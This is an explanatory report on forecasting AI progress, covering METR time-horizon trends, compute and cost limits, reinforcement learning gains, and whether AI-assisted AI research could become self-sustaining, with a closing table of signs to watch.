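A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after it begins. In the next hypothetical example, the horizon doubles every seven months for two years and every fourteen months after that.

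| Doublings needed | Months without a slowdown | Months with a slowdown | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 6 | 42 | 60 | 18 |
| 9 | 63 | 102 | 39 |

If the levelling off in the largest models is real, the delays get much longer. In a version of the forecast that allows for it, even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

These dates already look too pessimistic. At seven months per doubling, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would have grown to a 40-hour working week in early 2028, but the best models reportedly reached that length in September 2026. Extra compute doesn't seem to explain the difference, at least at Anthropic, where METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration. So the horizon doesn't grow strictly in proportion to compute. The model could still be right that progress would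 be slower with less compute. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth "somewhat", and expected extra investment in better methods to partly offset the slowdown.

Money is one limit on the growth of computing power. Suppose a company spends $50 billion a year on computing, and each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before. To keep growing its computing power 3.3-fold a year, the company would have to spend over $3.6 trillion a year five years later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) names power, capital and the growth of the whole economy as possible constraints. A data centre also needs chips and a site that local people will accept, and a shortage of any one of these can leave the rest idle.

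Trouble with compute should be visible to outsiders before it affects any benchmark, because a developer needs time to turn new computing power into a finished model. The first signs would be smaller spending plans, cancelled chip orders, or data centers waiting for electricity. Cuts by several developers in the same few months would be much more serious than a single cancelled site, since a company that cancels one site may be building elsewhere.

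### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. A model trained this way on long programming tasks can learn to test its own code, notice dead ends and try something else. These habits matter much more on a two-day task than on a two-minute one.

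A developer can briefly speed up progress by moving existing computing power into reinforcement learning. In the invented example below, total training compute triples every year, while the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% and then stays there.

| Year | Total compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
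| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 | |
| 1 | 300 | 10% | 30 | 30-fold |
| 2 | 900 | 50% | 450 | 15-fold |
| 3 | 2,700 | 50% | 1,350 | 3-fold |

In year 3, the compute used for reinforcement learning grows threefold, down from 15-fold, although the company's total compute is growing as fast as ever. The company can't repeat the 15-fold growth, because raising reinforcement learning's share of compute from 50% to 100% would only double the amount and would leave nothing for pretraining. Models keep their earlier gains, so the horizon stays above the old trend line but grows at the old rate again.

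The burst may have been weaker than this arithmetic suggests. ryan_greenblatt pointed out in August 2025 that no very large jump had followed, even though developers had also completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027 on the grounds that the gains from reinforcement learning were a one-off. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, but the forecast runs through the end of 2027. If the paper was right about reinforcement learning, something else must be driving the gains by now.

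That is quite possible. In the example above, pretraining compute grows only 1.7-fold in year 2, while compute shifts toward reinforcement learning. It grows threefold in year 3, once that shift is over. A developer that has finished the shift can therefore expand pretraining faster again, and OpenAI's pretraining loss did start to fall much faster in 2026. AI help with research could also have filled the gap. Outsiders can't choose between these explanations without knowing how developers divide their computing power. Cunningham and colleagues include that division among the figures they would like AI companies to publish.

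Longer tasks also give a model fewer results to learn from. The 1,000 copies of a model that could complete 53 million ten-minute attempts in a year would complete fewer than 900,000 ten-hour ones. Each time the tasks double in length, the same computing power produces half as many results. Developers can partly make up for this by grading the intermediate steps, or by relying on habits the model learned on shorter tasks, but nobody outside the companies knows how well either works on projects of several weeks.

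If the gains from reinforcement learning were running out, progress would probably slow first in programming and mathematics, where developers have used it most. Progress would continue at its usual pace in work where they have barely used it, so the gap between checkable and uncheckable work would stop widening and might start to close. A saturated benchmark can produce the same pattern, so the comparison needs new tasks for both kinds of work.

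### More computation per task

An agent can use more computation on a task by reasoning longer before it acts, making more tool requests, or trying several solutions and keeping the best. Suppose it has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and reliable tests are available to identify a correct solution. With five independent attempts, its chance of solving the problem rises to 83%.

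The benefit is usually smaller, because attempts by the same model aren't independent. GPT-5 always failed some tasks near its horizon, and more attempts of the same kind would not have helped with those. On SWE-Marathon, the runs that used the most tokens did no better than those that used the fewest.

METR tries to give each agent enough tokens, so its chart doesn't hold computation constant. Horizons can therefore grow because models improve or because agents use more tokens, and the chart doesn't separate the two.

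Cost sets the limit here. Suppose an attempt at a 20-hour task costs $40, or $2 per hour of human work, and the cost quadruples whenever the task length doubles. An attempt at a 40-hour task then costs $160, or $4 an hour. After six doublings, an attempt at a 1,280-hour task costs about $164,000, or $128 an hour. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, which raises the cost to about $256 an hour. The horizon could grow smoothly through all six doublings while the agent went from much cheaper than a programmer to more expensive.

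The sign to look for is a cost per hour of human work that rises with each further doubling in task length. A higher cost per attempt is not enough, since longer tasks naturally cost more.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on cost. It compares Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of coding-agent tests. Astra used about a third as many tokens as Sol at 2.5 times the price per token, so it cost about the same, and it scored 2 points higher. Astra also matched Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task.

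The newer model didn't get its better score by writing more, at least in this comparison. But Astra's higher price per token may mean that it is a larger model that does more calculation for each token, or just that OpenAI wanted a higher margin. On a broader index of tests, Artificial Analysis found that Astra only equalled Sol's score, and its higher prices outweighed the savings in tokens. Neither index is much evidence about tasks that take a person a week.

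Developers can also spend far more on a task than their customers do. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference at something like 10,000-fold, though that is a rough guess. If developers already spend that much internally, public results understate what the models can do when cost is no limit, and developers have less room left to improve results by spending more.

Testers could separate the effect of better models from that of higher spending by running every new model at several fixed budgets, for example $10, $100 and $1,000 per attempt. If the time horizon at $100 keeps doubling, the models are getting better, or at least cheaper to run. If it stops growing while the horizon at $1,000 continues to grow, the gains are coming from spending more on computation.

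### AI help with AI research

Better models can speed up the research that produces still better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into stages. A more capable model does more research work. That work adds to total research effort, as long as there is enough computing power for experiments. More research effort then produces a more capable model.

The loop already operates, but it may be too weak to keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress while human staff and computing power stay fixed. They express the condition like this:

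a + b × c > 1

All three letters are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The first, a, is the direct effect of more efficient algorithms on the number of further improvements that researchers find in a month. It is often well below 1, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The second, b, is the effect of AI ability on that number, and c is the effect of more efficient algorithms on AI ability. With invented values of 0.3, 1 and 0.5, the total, a + bc, is 0.8. Each 1% improvement in algorithms then brings only 0.8% more discoveries, so percentage growth gradually slows. If b rises to 1.5, the total is 1.05 and percentage growth speeds up.

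Cunningham and colleagues translate the condition into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To meet it, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising. The models of 2024 and 2025 gained about 17 points a year. If the effect compounds, a 17-point gain would make research 4.3 times as productive at 9% per point and 11 times as productive at 15%.

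Naam uses the same model to estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. The other estimate is that the loop is too weak by a factor of less than two, and the gap between the two estimates shows that the available data leave the loop's strength very uncertain.

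METR's November assessment of Anthropic is evidence against very pessimistic estimates. Cotra calculated how much AI must be adding to research labour if it has doubled the company's overall rate of progress. Computing power is growing as before, so all of the extra progress must come from algorithms improving roughly two to three times as fast. Research requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, that speedup requires four to nine times as much labour. After allowing for the easy ideas that faster research has used up, she estimates about a tenfold increase. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

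Cotra compares the tenfold figure to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Giving each researcher ten colleagues would help less, because people get in each other's way. The estimate is very uncertain, partly because METR's figure for the speed-up is also very uncertain.

Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that once horizons reached tens of hours, as they now have, AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research, and that this would shorten the wait for a one-month horizon.

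AI help might make up for slower growth in compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour to their model, using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff grew 1.6-fold a year. On those estimates, if compute growth halved, research labour would have to grow five- to sevenfold a year to keep the horizon on its old path. Hiring people can't achieve that, but AI could if each year it made researchers three to four times as productive as the year before. A tenfold boost over a year or two would be in that range, though productivity would have to keep growing at that rate.

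A July note by METR (2026) lists several things that could stop the gains from continuing, including shortages of data, experiments, and computing power for training models or running AI researchers. AI might also become very good at a few kinds of optimisation without getting better at the rest of research. METR didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

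Davidson thinks the assessment of Anthropic refutes the strictest version of the argument about experiments, because extra labour could not have doubled the pace if computing power for experiments were already the bottleneck. But the bottleneck could appear later, and some algorithms may work only in very large models, so developers could not discover them without larger training runs. He now considers a self-sustaining acceleration more likely, but far from inevitable.

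Earlier work was also divided. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns once AI did the research itself. Tadepalli finds that AI has to improve fast enough in two ways, by learning to do more kinds of research task and by needing less computing power for each one. The first looks fast enough, but the second is borderline, because doubling total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and progress would fade if that figure were below 2. Both were fast enough in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against treating that as a probability. His model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

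The length of each cycle in the loop matters too. If the first cycle takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many cycles fit into a year. If training and testing a new model always takes at least two months, at most six fit into a year, however clever the researchers are. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that progress can't become infinite at a finite date unless the cycle time quickly approaches zero, though progress could still be faster than exponential.

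By Cotra's reasoning, figures such as the share of research that AI leads could level off before any benchmark does. As ideas get harder to find, the boost from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace of progress. If staff reported a twelvefold boost in October and the same boost a year later, progress should already be slowing. However, companies choose whether to publish such figures, and some of the figures cannot exceed 100%.

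### Reading the signs

Revenue and stock-market success are among the most visible signs of progress, but also among the least useful. Revenue depends on prices, sales contracts and how quickly customers adopt a product, so it can keep rising for years after models stop improving, or stall during a price war even as models improve quickly. Newsroom America notes that Anthropic's stock-market launch was very successful, but that success reflects what investors expect, and it matters mainly because it helps pay for computing power.

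Release frequency is a poor measure of how fast agents improve, because developers choose how to divide their progress among releases. Twelve monthly models that each lengthen the horizon by a quarter of a doubling produce three doublings in a year, the same as three models that each double it. A long gap between releases doesn't necessarily mean progress has slowed either, since developers may be withholding stronger models.

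The stronger signs have innocent explanations as well, so a change in one of them is a reason to look at the others.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several developers cut their plans for computing power | They need less because training has become more efficient | OpenAI's 2025 plans implied slower growth from about 2028 |
| Gains shrink on tasks that a program can check | The benchmark has too few hard tasks left | Not visible in METR's November results |
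| Cost per hour of human work rises with each doubling | Developers raised prices, or testers used the most expensive settings | Mixed for GPT-6 Astra; no good data on week-long tasks |
| Pretraining loss falls more slowly | A developer has finished catching up after a weak period | Loss fell faster in 2026 at OpenAI and, less clearly, at Anthropic |
| AI's contribution to research stops rising | The measure is near its ceiling, or researchers delegate harder work | Still rising in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures |
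| Leading models come out less often (weak) | Longer safety tests, or larger steps between models | Releases are frequent, which says little about pace |
| Revenue grows more slowly (weak) | Price cuts, competition or slow adoption | Not a usable measure of ability in either direction |
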